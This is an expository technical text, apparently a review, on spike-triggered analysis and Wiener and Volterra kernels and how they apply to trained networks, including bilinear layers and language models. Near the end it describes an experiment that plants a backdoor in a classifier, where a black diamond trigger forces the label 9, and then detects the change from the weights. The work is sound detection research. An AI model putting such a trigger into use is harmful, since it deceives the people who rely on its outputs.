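Physiologists call a direction excitatory if spike-triggering stimuli have higher variance along it than the full stimulus set, and suppressive if they have lower variance. In the simplest cases, these names describe how the direction affects firing. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron in which one filter raised the firing rate and the squared outputs of two others reduced it by division. The 250,000 stimuli, each with 48 dimensions, produced 30,444 spikes. The STA recovered the first filter. Two eigenvalues of the spike-triggered covariance fell well below the rest, and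 their eigenvectors spanned approximately the same plane as the two dividing filters.

The names can also mislead. In the table above, the rectified unit has a variance of 0.43 along its own filter, so an analyst who looked only at variance would call that filter suppressive. Removing the STA's direction before computing the covariance avoids this mistake. But a filter can both raise the response and contribute to the signal that divides it, and the analysis will still give it a single label. Schwartz and colleagues call the labelling crude for this reason.

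The eigenvectors should not be mistaken for the unit's parts either. Take a unit with two perpendicular filters of length 1,

f(x) = (k₁·x)² + (k₂·x)²

and replace them with (k₁ + k₂)/√2 and (k₁ − k₂)/√2. The response to every input stays the same. No experiment that observes only inputs and outputs could tell the two descriptions apart, and any other rotation of the pair would do as well. The data determine the plane that the filters span, which is the relevant subspace, and leave the choice of axes within it open.

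The eigenvectors from STC are always perpendicular to one another, even though a unit's filters usually aren't. When Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that rectified, squared and added the outputs of two overlapping filters, the STA fell between the two filters and the significant eigenvector was perpendicular to the STA. Neither matched a real filter, but together they spanned the plane containing both filters. For a network, this means that STC can recover the correct subspace even when its eigenvectors resemble nothing in the preceding layers.

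Once the subspace is known, the analyst can estimate N within it. With one or two filters, this only requires sorting the inputs into bins by their filter outputs and averaging the response in each bin. For spikes, this amounts to dividing the histogram of spike-triggering inputs by the histogram of all inputs. Binning doesn't assume a form for N, whereas the polynomial expansions of Wiener and Volterra need many terms to fit even a simple saturating curve. But the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of filters, so with more than two or three filters the analyst usually has to assume some form for N.

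Both methods also assume that the response depends on the stimulus alone. This is false for real neurons, because each spike affects the chance of the next one. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall showed that this can distort the results, using the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its input current with a slow leak, fires at a threshold and resets to zero. The model's true filter is a decaying exponential. The STA had a different shape, and the covariance analysis produced more and more significant eigenvectors as the data accumulated, none of which was the exponential. They recovered the right filter only by restricting the analysis to spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence and separating out the effects of the silence itself. An ordinary feedforward classifier computes each response from its current input alone, so in this respect it suits spike-triggered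 analysis better than real neurons do.

### Filters in the monkey's visual cortex

Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, applied both analyses to 59 macaque V1 neurons. Textbook models at the time described a simple cell with one filter and a complex cell with two, combined as in the energy unit. Under these models, the covariance analysis should have found no filters beyond the STA in simple cells and exactly two in complex cells.

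The stimulus was a row of 8 to 32 bars at the cell's preferred orientation. Every 10 milliseconds each bar turned black or white at random, and each input consisted of the last 16 frames. Recordings lasted 15 to 80 minutes per cell, and the analysis covered only cells with at least 50 spikes per dimension. These cells averaged 229 spikes per dimension, or 55,000 spikes in all. For the significance test, the experimenters used 500 random time shifts and a stricter 99% band.

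They found more filters than the models allowed in both types of cell:

| | Simple cells (18) | Complex cells (41) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook model | One filter, which the STA recovers | Zero STA and two excitatory filters |
| Excitatory filters found by STC | One to three in addition to the STA | More than two in many cells |
| Example cell | STA, three excitatory and four suppressive filters | Weak STA, seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters |

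Across both types, 41 of the 59 cells had significant suppressive filters. In cells that preferred one direction of motion, these filters were mostly tuned to the opposite direction. Suppression acted mainly by dividing the response, and on average the strongest suppression cut the response to the strongest excitation by 63%. A search for the stimulus that drives such a cell most could easily miss the suppression, since the best stimulus avoids activating the suppressive filters.

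Black and white bars are not Gaussian, so the guarantee for STC did not strictly apply. Rust and colleagues used them because Gaussian bars have lower contrast and evoked too few spikes in most cells. They corrected for a known artefact of binary stimuli, and repeated the experiment with Gaussian noise in six cells that responded well enough. The two stimuli gave similar numbers of filters, and matching filters resembled each other far more than expected by chance.

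In a better test, the experimenters turned individual eigenvectors from some complex cells into movies and showed them to the same cell. In one case the textbook energy model predicted only a weak response to the sixth excitatory filter, but the cell responded strongly, as the full model had predicted. Adding a suppressive filter to an excitatory one reduced the response, again as predicted. The movies had less contrast than the original bars, and the full model predicted the size of the responses correctly only after the experimenters rescaled the filter outputs, by a factor of 5 for the example cell. The filters thus generalized to a new kind of stimulus better than the nonlinearity did.

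The number of filters found depends on the amount of data. In 2002, Touryan and colleagues applied a related method to complex cells in cats and found two excitatory filters in most cells and no suppressive ones. Rust and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that they recorded more spikes, and they too found fewer filters when they analysed smaller portions of their own data. More spikes also make smaller effects detectable. With 50 spikes per dimension, a direction must change the variance by about 14% to be detected, compared with about 7% with 229. The filter counts from Rust and colleagues are therefore lower bounds, and a cell reported to have two filters may have others that a longer recording would reveal.

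A cell with more STC filters does not necessarily detect more kinds of feature. In many complex cells, the two strongest filters covered the centre of the receptive field, and the weaker ones were faint there and strong at the edges. Rust and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simulated cell built from five copies of the energy model's filter pair, each shifted slightly to the side. STC applied to the simulated cell returned filters much like those of the real cells, but none of them matched the shifted copies from which the cell was built.

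## Wiener and Volterra kernels

Predicting a unit's responses from the STA and STC requires fitting N separately. Another approach is to write the response as a polynomial in the pixels and estimate the coefficients. This requires no assumption about the number of filters, but in practice the investigator has to limit the polynomial's degree.

### One coefficient for every combination of pixels

The polynomial is called a Volterra series, after Vito Volterra, who introduced it in 1887 for systems whose output depends on past inputs. For a unit that receives a single image, it reads

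f(x) = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i) xᵢ + Σᵢⱼ h₂(i,j) xᵢxⱼ + …

The coefficients of each order make up a kernel. If pixel values are deviations from mid-grey, the kernels have simple meanings:

- h₀ is the baseline, the response to a blank grey image.
- h₁ gives each pixel a weight, so it can be displayed as an image.
- h₂ gives each pair of pixels an interaction. Its diagonal entries h₂(i,i) multiply squared pixel values, so they treat bright and dark alike.

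*Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System*, a tutorial by Miller, Vildavski and Norcia (2008), defines an interaction as the response to two inputs together minus the sum of the responses to each alone. For a unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)² from two pixels, setting either pixel alone to 1 gives a response of 1 and setting both to 1 gives 4, so the interaction is 2. This is twice h₂(1,2), because the pair appears in the second-order sum as both (1,2) and (2,1). In a purely linear unit, every interaction is zero.

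Kernels above second order describe interactions among three or more pixels, so stopping at second order means assuming these interactions are negligible. Miller and colleagues note that experimenters usually check this assumption afterwards by testing whether the truncated model predicts the responses.

For a smooth unit, the Volterra series is the Taylor series around a mid-grey image. The first-order kernel is the gradient at that image, and the second-order kernel is half the matrix of second derivatives there. Both kernels describe the unit's behaviour near that single input.

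### How Wiener separated the terms

The terms of a Volterra series overlap when the inputs are random. A squared pixel value is never negative, so a quadratic term raises the mean response, just as a larger constant would. A cubic term rises and falls with the pixel, so it acts partly like a linear one. As Korenberg and Hunter (1990) explain in *The Identification of Nonlinear Biological Systems*, a least-squares fit must therefore solve for all the kernels together. Adding another order can change the coefficients already found.

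Norbert Wiener removed the overlap by subtracting from each term whatever the lower-order terms could predict under Gaussian white noise. If the noise has variance σ², the first four terms are

G₀ = g₀

G₁ = Σᵢ g₁(i) xᵢ

G₂ = Σᵢⱼ g₂(i,j) xᵢxⱼ − σ² Σᵢ g₂(i,i)

G₃ = Σᵢⱼₗ g₃(i,j,l) xᵢxⱼxₗ − 3σ² Σᵢⱼ g₃(i,j,j) xᵢ

The coefficients g are the Wiener kernels, and the response is the sum of the terms. The subtraction in G₂ makes its average zero, and the one in G₃ removes the part that behaves like a linear term. Since the terms are now uncorrelated, their variances add:

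Var f = σ² Σᵢ g₁(i)² + 2σ⁴ Σᵢⱼ g₂(i,j)² + …

Each order thus accounts for a definite share of the variance. Franz and Schölkopf (2006) add in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* that a truncated Wiener series has the smallest mean squared error of any polynomial of the same degree. The first three terms therefore give the best quadratic description of a unit under that noise.

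The kernels of the two series generally differ. The Volterra baseline h₀ is the response to a blank image, whereas g₀ is the mean response to noise. For the energy unit (k·x)², these are 0 and σ². *Single neuron computation*, by Hong, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, relates the other kernels in the same way. In the notation used here, the first-order relation is

g₁(i) = h₁(i) + 3σ² Σⱼ h₃(i,j,j) + …

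The Wiener kernel thus absorbs part of every higher odd-order Volterra kernel, by an amount that depends on the noise.

### Estimating the kernels by cross-correlation

Wiener's own measurement procedure expanded each kernel in a set of standard functions, which an experimenter had to cut off at some point. Lee and Schetzen (1965) avoided the expansion in *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation*. They multiplied the response by products of inputs and averaged:

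g₀ = f̄

g₁(i) = E[f(x) xᵢ] / σ²

g₂(i,j) = E[(f(x) − f̄) xᵢxⱼ] / 2σ⁴

This works because each product of inputs is uncorrelated with every Wiener term of higher order. Lower-order terms can still contribute to the average. When i = j, for example, the mean response contributes, so the last formula subtracts f̄ first.

Third-order kernels have a similar problem. If two of the three inputs coincide, the linear term adds error to the estimate. For signals in time, *Statistical Communication Theory*, an MIT progress report in which Lee and Schetzen derived the method, suggests choosing delays that are nearly equal but never identical. Pixels have no equivalent of nearly equal delays, so for an image unit the analyst has to subtract the lower-order prediction before averaging.

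In *Volterra representation and Wiener-like identification of nonlinear systems*, Palm and Pöpel (1985) write that the cross-correlation method made Wiener's theory accessible to many more experimenters because it was fairly easy to run on widely available computers.

The same averages appear in spike-triggered analysis. The first-order kernel is the plain cross-correlation c divided by σ². The second-order kernel is the signed counterpart of the STC divided by 2σ⁴. For non-negative responses, with a standing for the STA, the standard STC satisfies

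STC = (2σ⁴/f̄) g₂ − a aᵀ

Hong and colleagues derive the equivalent relation for spikes, so one can calculate the first two kernels from the noise variance, the mean response, the STA and the STC, and vice versa.

Subtracting the STA's contribution, a aᵀ, hides the filter of the exponential unit exp(k·x) from the STC and makes the filter of the rectified unit max(0, k·x) look suppressive. At σ = 1, the two units' second-order kernels along k are +0.82 and +0.20 respectively, so both filters appear with a positive sign. Analysts who have the STC can avoid both problems by adding a aᵀ back.

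### A unit whose first-order kernel depends on the noise

Consider a unit that cubes the output of one filter, r = s³ with s = k·x. Its Volterra series has a single term, which is cubic, and the gradient at mid-grey is zero. But under noise of variance 1, the first-order Wiener kernel along k is

g₁ = E[s³ · s] = E[s⁴] = 3

The Wiener expansion splits the response into uncorrelated parts:

s³ = 3s + (s³ − 3s)

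The variance of s³ is E[s⁶] = 15. The linear part 3s has variance 9 and the remainder has variance 6, so the linear Wiener term explains 60% of the unit's variance even though its Volterra series has no linear term. Both descriptions are correct, because the Volterra kernel describes responses to very small departures from grey, while the Wiener kernel gives the slope of the best straight line through the responses to noise.

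If the noise has variance σ², the kernel becomes 3σ². Doubling the contrast of the noise multiplies the kernel by four, although the unit has not changed and the linear share of the variance stays at 60%. A Wiener kernel therefore depends on both the unit and the stimulus ensemble, and its value means little without the noise level.

For some units, even the sign of the first-order kernel depends on the noise level. The unit s³ − 3s has a first-order kernel of 3σ² − 3, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At σ = 0.5 the kernel is −2.25, so the unit appears to prefer the opposite of its filter. At σ = 2 it is +9. At σ = 1 it is zero, and the STA would not reveal the filter. An analysis at a single noise level could therefore be badly misleading, but repeating it at several levels can detect the problem.

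### Reading a second-order kernel

A second-order kernel of a 28 by 28 image is a matrix with 784 rows. Each row can be reshaped into an image that shows how one pixel interacts with all the others, but hundreds of such images are hard to take in. Eigenvectors are easier to interpret. If g₂ has eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1 and eigenvalues λᵢ, then

Σᵢⱼ g₂(i,j) xᵢxⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector acts as a filter whose squared output raises the response if λᵢ is positive and lowers it if λᵢ is negative. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, analyzed quadratic units this way after an algorithm had learned them from moving 16 by 16 patches of natural images. In one unit, the two leading eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54, were striped patches that differed only by a quarter-cycle shift of the stripes.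 The unit therefore responded strongly to one orientation wherever the stripes fell, like a complex cell. The two most negative eigenvalues, −5.00 and −4.96, belonged to stripes at right angles to the preferred ones.

They also computed the best stimulus for the whole quadratic description, including the linear term. As in activation maximization, they fixed the length of the input at r, which for an image of a given size fixes its overall contrast. The linear term dominates at low contrast, so the best stimulus points along the first-order kernel, but it approaches the leading eigenvector as contrast increases.

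For example, suppose a unit computes a·x + (b·x)², where a and b are now perpendicular filters of length 1. Up to r = 0.5, the best stimulus points exactly along a. At r = 1 it is 60 degrees from a, and at r = 10 it is 87 degrees from a, almost along b. The image that activation maximization returns for such a unit therefore depends partly on the chosen contrast. Berkes and Wiskott set r to the average length of the inputs to keep the result typical, but they warn that the best stimulus can still be an artificial input that pushes the unit far outside its normal range. They consider the best stimulus an incomplete description of the unit, though very informative in practice.

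The directions in which the response barely changes are also informative. At most inputs there are many such directions, since for an input with d pixels and fixed length, d − 2 directions leave the response unchanged to first order. Berkes and Wiskott therefore start from the best stimulus, where every direction normally lowers the response, and look for those that lower it least. Without a linear term, the best stimulus is r v₁, and turning it by an angle α towards vᵢ gives a quadratic response of

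r² (λ₁ cos²α + λᵢ sin²α)

Turning the stimulus towards a direction whose λᵢ is close to λ₁ hardly reduces the response. In the striped unit, a 90-degree turn towards one such direction shifted the stripes and left 99.6% of the maximum response. Turning towards another direction changed the stripes' orientation, and the response dropped below 80% of the maximum after 55 degrees.

Some of these tolerances could arise by chance. To check, Berkes and Wiskott compared them with those of random quadratic units whose outputs had the same mean and variance. They judged 28% of the tolerances significant, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three.

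### What activation maximization finds in a quadratic unit

Suppose a unit is purely quadratic:

f(x) = 3(v₁·x)² + 2(v₂·x)² − 3(v₃·x)²

An image of length r can produce a response of at most 3r², and only r v₁ and −r v₁ produce that maximum. Gradient ascent finds one of them because each step multiplies the component of the image along vᵢ by 1 + 2ελᵢ, where ε is the step size. With ε = 0.05, the factors are 1.3, 1.2 and 0.7. After 100 steps, the component along v₁ has grown about 3,000 times as much as the one along v₂, and the component along v₃ has practically disappeared. Rescaling the image to length r does not change the ratios between components.

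The search returns the same image for the simpler unit 3(v₁·x)². Under white noise, the variance of each quadratic term is proportional to λᵢ², so the v₁ term explains 9/22, or 41%, of the original unit's variance. The suppressive term explains another 41% but does not appear in the image.

Minimizing the response would reveal v₃, and a diverse batch might include v₂. But with ten excitatory filters of different strengths, an investigator would have to know how many images to generate and how strongly to penalize similarity between them. Given enough data to estimate it, the second-order kernel provides all the filters with their strengths and signs.

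### The number of coefficients

The second-order kernel is symmetric, so an image with d inputs has d(d + 1)/2 separate coefficients. Higher orders have far more:

| Input | Order | Separate coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 grey image | 2 | 307,720 |
| 28 by 28 grey image | 3 | about 81 million |
| 16 by 16 grey patch | 5 | about 9.5 billion |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 2 | about 11.3 billion |

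Estimating many coefficients by cross-correlation is inaccurate even for a unit without noise, because the variation caused by the rest of the image acts like noise in each average. Estimating M coefficients from T images adds a prediction error of roughly M/T times the unit's variance. With a million noise samples of a 28 by 28 image, this error is about 31% of the variance for the second-order kernel but less than 0.1% for the first-order one. The colour image would need more than 11 billion samples before the error fell below the unit's variance.

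One remedy is to assume that the kernel has low rank, meaning that a few eigenvectors account for all of it:

g₂ ≈ λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + λₖvₖvₖᵀ

If the response depends on only k filters, the second-order kernel measured with white noise has rank at most k, so assuming a low-rank kernel is no stronger than assuming a small relevant subspace. For a 224 by 224 colour image, four eigenvectors take about 600,000 numbers, while the full kernel takes 11.3 billion. The nested significance test for spike-triggered covariance (STC) already makes a similar reduction.

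Higher-order kernels can have low-rank forms too. Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva (2021), in *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems*, treat a system as a sum of branches, each with a filter, a nonlinearity and a second filter. They use the kernels to set up a problem in which each branch contributes one simple term, then solve it for the filters. This makes the kernels easier to interpret, but the method requires already estimated kernels, and its search can get stuck in a local minimum.

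Franz and Schölkopf instead avoid writing out the coefficients. Their method is called kernel regression, where "kernel" has a different meaning: a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Given training images u₁ to u_T, they model the unit as

f(x) ≈ Σₜ αₜ (1 + uₜ·x)ᵖ

Multiplying out the bracket produces every combination of pixels up to order p. The fit has only T unknowns, the weights αₜ, whatever the degree. When p = 2, the Volterra kernels follow directly:

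h₀ = Σₜ αₜ, h₁ = 2 Σₜ αₜuₜ, h₂ = Σₜ αₜuₜuₜᵀ

The first-order kernel is a weighted sum of stimuli, like the STA, but its weights are fitted by the regression, whereas the STA uses the responses as weights. The regression corrects for accidental correlations in the sample, which cross-correlation ignores, and doesn't require Gaussian inputs. In a test on the brightness of a computer monitor, with up to 1,000 training examples, cross-correlation gave errors orders of magnitude larger than regression did.

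In their most ambitious test, Franz and Schölkopf simulated a unit that raised the output of a 16 by 16 filter to the fifth power. They recovered a recognizable image of the filter from 2,500 noise patches, with 10% noise added to the responses. This is encouraging, but the case was easy in one respect, because the STA of such a unit also points along its filter, given enough data. They acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem of dimensionality in general, and that it works when the unit has a suitably smooth structure. When there are fewer samples than coefficients, many different polynomials fit the training responses perfectly, so a fit can be judged only by how well it predicts responses to new inputs.

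### Limits of the expansion

A better estimator doesn't help if the Wiener or Volterra series cannot represent the unit. Palm and Poggio (1977) argue in *Wiener-like system identification in physiology* that the practical limitations of these methods reflect intrinsic conceptual and mathematical problems. Franz and Schölkopf cite another 1977 paper by Palm and Poggio for the result that the two series cover different classes of system, neither of which contains the other.

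Korenberg and Hunter describe a system that has a Volterra series but no Wiener series. It squares a signal and then filters it over time, so continuous white noise makes its mean output infinite. This problem doesn't arise when time is divided into steps or when the input is an image with finitely many pixels. They also describe a system with a dead zone, where changes in the input have no effect, which can have a Wiener series but no exact Volterra series.

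Dead zones are a concern in trained networks because many units rectify. The unit max(0, k·x − 3) outputs zero at mid-grey and for some distance around it, so all its derivatives there are zero and its Taylor series predicts zero output for every input. The Wiener kernels are nonzero because noise occasionally crosses the threshold, but the first-order kernel is only about 0.0013 along k at σ = 1. A second-order truncation leaves out a larger share of the variance as the threshold rises.

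A polynomial can still approximate such a unit, since over a bounded set of inputs some polynomial comes as close as desired to any continuous function. But the polynomial's coefficients are not the derivatives at mid-grey, and its degree may have to be very high. Palm (1978) shows in *On representation and approximation of nonlinear systems* that all analytic systems have Volterra-like representations. The type of approximation determines which systems simpler models can approximate.

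A polynomial approximation of the kind just described can keep the error small at every input in the bounded set, but a Wiener series only keeps the average squared error over the noise small. Its predictions can therefore be far off for inputs that the noise almost never produces. For the cubic unit under noise of variance 1, the best linear description predicts a response of 30 at s = 10, where the true response is 1,000.

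## The case for using a network's weights and gradients directly

Physiologists estimate kernels from thousands of random stimuli because they can't see most of the circuit that drives a neuron or measure the strength of every connection in it. Researchers can read every connection and weight in a trained network, so sampling seems wasteful. Kernels are still useful because a few filters are much easier to understand than millions of weights, but researchers may be able to calculate the kernels instead of estimating them.

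### Average gradients are Wiener kernels

The link between gradients and kernels is Stein's lemma, a result from statistics. Let z be a Gaussian variable with mean 0, variance 1 and density p(z). This density satisfies p′(z) = −z p(z), so integration by parts gives

E[f(z) z] = −∫ f(z) p′(z) dz = ∫ f′(z) p(z) dz = E[f′(z)]

as long as f doesn't grow too fast at the extremes. The same step works for each pixel of a noise image while the others stay fixed. If the noise has variance σ², then

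E[f(x) xᵢ] = σ² E[∂f/∂xᵢ]

The left side is the cross-correlation that Lee and Schetzen divided by σ² to measure the first-order Wiener kernel. Applying the lemma again gives the second-order kernel:

g₁(i) = E[∂f/∂xᵢ]

g₂(i,j) = ½ E[∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ]

The first-order kernel is therefore the unit's average gradient over the noise, and the second-order kernel is half its average matrix of second derivatives. The Volterra kernels of a smooth unit use the same derivatives at a single input, mid-grey. For units with one filter k of length 1, where s = k·x and σ = 1, the formulas give these values along k:

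| Unit | Gradient | First-order kernel | Second-order kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, s) | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| s² | 2s | 0 | 1 |
| s³ | 3s² | 3 | 0 |
| exp(s) | exp(s) | 1.65 | 0.82 |

The rectified unit in the first row needs some care. Its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is constant everywhere else, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. A program that averaged second derivatives over samples would return zero and miss the kernel. *SmoothHess* (2023) notes this problem for rectified networks in general and avoids it with a version of Stein's lemma that needs only gradients:

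g₂(i,j) = E[xᵢ ∂f/∂xⱼ] / 2σ²

For the rectified unit, this gives the correct value of 0.20.

Even when the analyst samples inputs, gradients provide far more information per sample than responses do. For an active rectified unit with 784 inputs, one gradient gives the filter's direction exactly, whereas the STA is still about 13 degrees off after 10,000 spikes. If a unit has several filters, each gradient is a weighted sum of them, so it lies in the relevant subspace. Gradients at enough different inputs span the whole subspace, and the analyst doesn't need a significance test because the gradients have exactly zero component along irrelevant directions.

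Sampling gradients doesn't help characterize a unit that noise never activates, because its gradient is zero on every sample. Characterizing such a unit requires a calculation from the weights.

### Fitting a polynomial without samples

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, did this calculation for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output:

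f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ is the filter of one hidden unit, and b₁ sets the thresholds. The function φ is a nonlinearity such as rectification, and W₂ combines the hidden units into outputs. The best linear description takes five steps:

1. Assume that the inputs are Gaussian with a known mean μ and covariance C.
2. Work out the distribution of the sums y = W₁x + b₁. Weighted sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so y has mean W₁μ + b₁ and covariance W₁CW₁ᵀ.
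3. Compute the average output E[φ(yₕ)] and the average slope E[φ′(yₕ)] of each hidden unit h. Both are integrals over one variable, and for rectification they have simple formulas.
4. Use Stein's lemma to find how each hidden unit covaries with each pixel: Cov(φ(yₕ), xⱼ) = Cov(yₕ, xⱼ) E[φ′(yₕ)].
5. Combine these covariances using W₂ and insert them into the standard formula for linear regression.

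For a rectified unit, the average slope is the probability pₕ that the unit is active. The input covariance then cancels, and the fitted filter for one output is

Σₕ vₕ pₕ wₕ

where wₕ is the filter of hidden unit h and vₕ is its weight in that output. In other words, the filter is what remains if we replace each rectifier with its probability of being active.

The quadratic fit also requires averages of products such as φ(yₕ)xᵢxⱼ. Belrose and Rigg split each pixel into a part that yₕ predicts and a remainder that is independent of yₕ, which again leaves integrals over one variable. For white noise of variance 1 and rectified hidden units, the second-order kernel is

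½ Σₕ vₕ qₕ wₕwₕᵀ

where qₕ is the probability density of yₕ at the threshold. A hidden unit that rarely comes near its threshold is almost linear over the noise, so it adds little to this kernel.

Belrose and Rigg present these fits as least-squares polynomials. Under Gaussian white noise, the least-squares polynomial of a given degree is the truncated Wiener expansion. If the Gaussian inputs are correlated, the same is true after a change of coordinates that removes the correlations. The kernels are the ones a physiologist would estimate, but without sampling error.

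Belrose and Rigg tested the fits on a rectified network trained on MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. The stimulus ensemble was a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images. People find samples from this mixture hard to distinguish from real digits. At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear fit began to get much worse between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept declining until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learned to use correlations between pixels.

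Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the linear filters matter causally. A standard matrix decomposition turns the ten filters, one per digit, into ten perpendicular patterns ordered by strength. They removed the strongest patterns from every test image and ran the original network on the result. Accuracy fell below 50% with the four strongest patterns removed and to near chance with all ten removed, although people could still read the digits. The network clearly relies on these patterns, which make up only ten of the images' 784 dimensions. Removing ten other patterns of similar contrast would be a useful control.

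The 95% figure depended on sampled inputs as well as the weights. For MNIST images, the covariance matrix of the quadratic features has about 95 billion entries. Under white noise this matrix is diagonal and easy to invert, but under the mixture, which resembles real digits, it is neither. Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated the quadratic fit for white noise and then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

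The method also stops at second order in practice, because the number of coefficients grows too fast. If the best quadratic fit to a network is poor, the method can do little to improve on it.

### Deeper networks

The formulas above require Gaussian sums, but the sums in later layers are no longer Gaussian because a rectified Gaussian variable is never negative. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives exact formulas for the mean and variance of a trained rectified network's output and checks them against sampling. Increasing the number of samples from a thousand to a million reduced the disagreement about the mean by a factor of 32, which is about what we would expect if sampling error were the only cause. Extending the approach to more layers would require treating every layer's activity as Gaussian, so the results would no longer be exact.

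Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, correct for the departures from a Gaussian distribution by carrying the mean, the covariance and some higher-order statistics through the network layer by layer. At each nonlinearity they use Hermite polynomials, the one-variable version of Wiener's uncorrelated terms. This estimates the network's average response to Gaussian noise, which is the zeroth-order Wiener kernel g₀. In principle, the same calculation would also give the first-order kernel g₁, because a small shift in the mean of the noise changes the average response by g₁ times the shift.

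In tests on random rectified networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling. The method also did well on rare events, which matters for units that noise seldom activates. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%.

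All of these networks had random weights, the only case the theoretical guarantees cover. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that an analyst with access to the training history could match any sampling method by reasoning from the weights. They call this conjecture bold, and trained networks are the hard case for it.

A Volterra series can also be computed from the weights. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) replaces each nonlinearity with its Taylor polynomial around zero, then multiplies out the layers to get one polynomial in the original inputs. The degree multiplies at every layer, so three layers of cubic approximations give a polynomial of degree 27, which has about 348 million coefficients for ten inputs. Morala and colleagues apply the method to tables of data with few variables and constrain the network during training to keep the computation manageable. Those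 constraints can't be applied to a network that has already been trained. The expansion also requires a smooth nonlinearity, so it fails at a rectifier's threshold.

### Layers that are exactly quadratic

A different solution is to build networks whose kernels are exact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, in which each unit multiplies the outputs of two filters:

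f(x) = (w·x)(v·x)

Multiplying out the product gives a quadratic form with the matrix ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ). A weighted sum of such units is also a quadratic form. Its matrix is the second-order kernel in both the Wiener and Volterra series. This matrix doesn't depend on the stimulus ensemble, so the description holds for every input.

The eigenvectors show what drives the unit. If w and v are perpendicular and have length 1, then

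(w·x)(v·x) = ½(e₁·x)² − ½(e₂·x)²

with e₁ = (w + v)/√2 and e₂ = (w − v)/√2. The unit has one excitatory and one suppressive direction of equal strength. Its STA is zero, and activation maximization finds only e₁.

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST and computed the matrix for each digit. Each matrix had only a few large eigenvalues. For the digit 5, the two strongest excitatory eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The suppressive eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but they generally responded to features that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks of the same size trained from different starting points had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

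Another test used a task with a known rule, taken from a puzzle by Stephen Casper. In the puzzle, a network labelled an image as true if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A negative reverses the sign of every pixel relative to mid-grey, so the network's rule is close to an energy unit, for which the STA is zero. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the hidden picture. This shows that the decomposition can recover a known rule, but it does not solve the original puzzle, because the method does not work on Casper's architecture.

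The weights also revealed a flaw in networks trained without regularization. Some eigenvectors had large values near the edge of the image, where pixels were active in fewer than 1% of the digits. Pearce and colleagues constructed a pattern confined to those pixels that made the network misclassify digits. Estimating filters from ordinary digits would probably not have exposed this flaw, because ordinary digits provide almost no data about those pixels.

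Stacking bilinear layers makes the description much longer. When Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) decompose stacked layers in *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper on the same approach, each eigenvector in the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first. The number of eigenvectors therefore grows exponentially with depth, and Pearce and colleagues consider this decomposition unlikely to be useful on its own for realistic models.

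### Language models

An experimenter cannot present white noise to a language model in the usual way, because the input is a sequence of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). But the model converts each token into a vector of continuous numbers, and later layers receive only such vectors. An analyst can therefore treat a single layer as the system to identify, and obtain its input vectors either by running the model on text or by sampling from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the vectors that text produces. Belrose and Rigg suggest applying their formulas to the feedforward layers of language models, where these internal vectors would be the inputs assumed to be Gaussian.

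A bilinear layer's kernel can be computed from its weights without sampling, although choosing which outputs to study may still require data. Pearce and colleagues analyzed small bilinear language models using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. In a hand-picked example from a model trained on children's stories, one output feature boosted positive words when a negation such as "not" coincided with negative sentiment. The feature's matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone predicted its activation with a correlation of 0.66.

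Across three models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors predicted most features with a correlation above 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to at most 56% of the variance, and the calculation included only inputs on which the feature was active. The features came from autoencoders trained on text, so the overall description still depended on a dataset.

More recent work uses exact polynomials to compare entire networks. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate from the weights how similar two polynomial networks' outputs are across all Gaussian inputs. In one experiment, they trained a bilinear classifier of house numbers to label any image as a 9 if it contained a small black diamond. The trick worked 96% of the time and left accuracy on ordinary images at 81%. The experimenters then measured how sharply each similarity score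 separated versions of the network from before and after the change, with higher values meaning a clearer separation:

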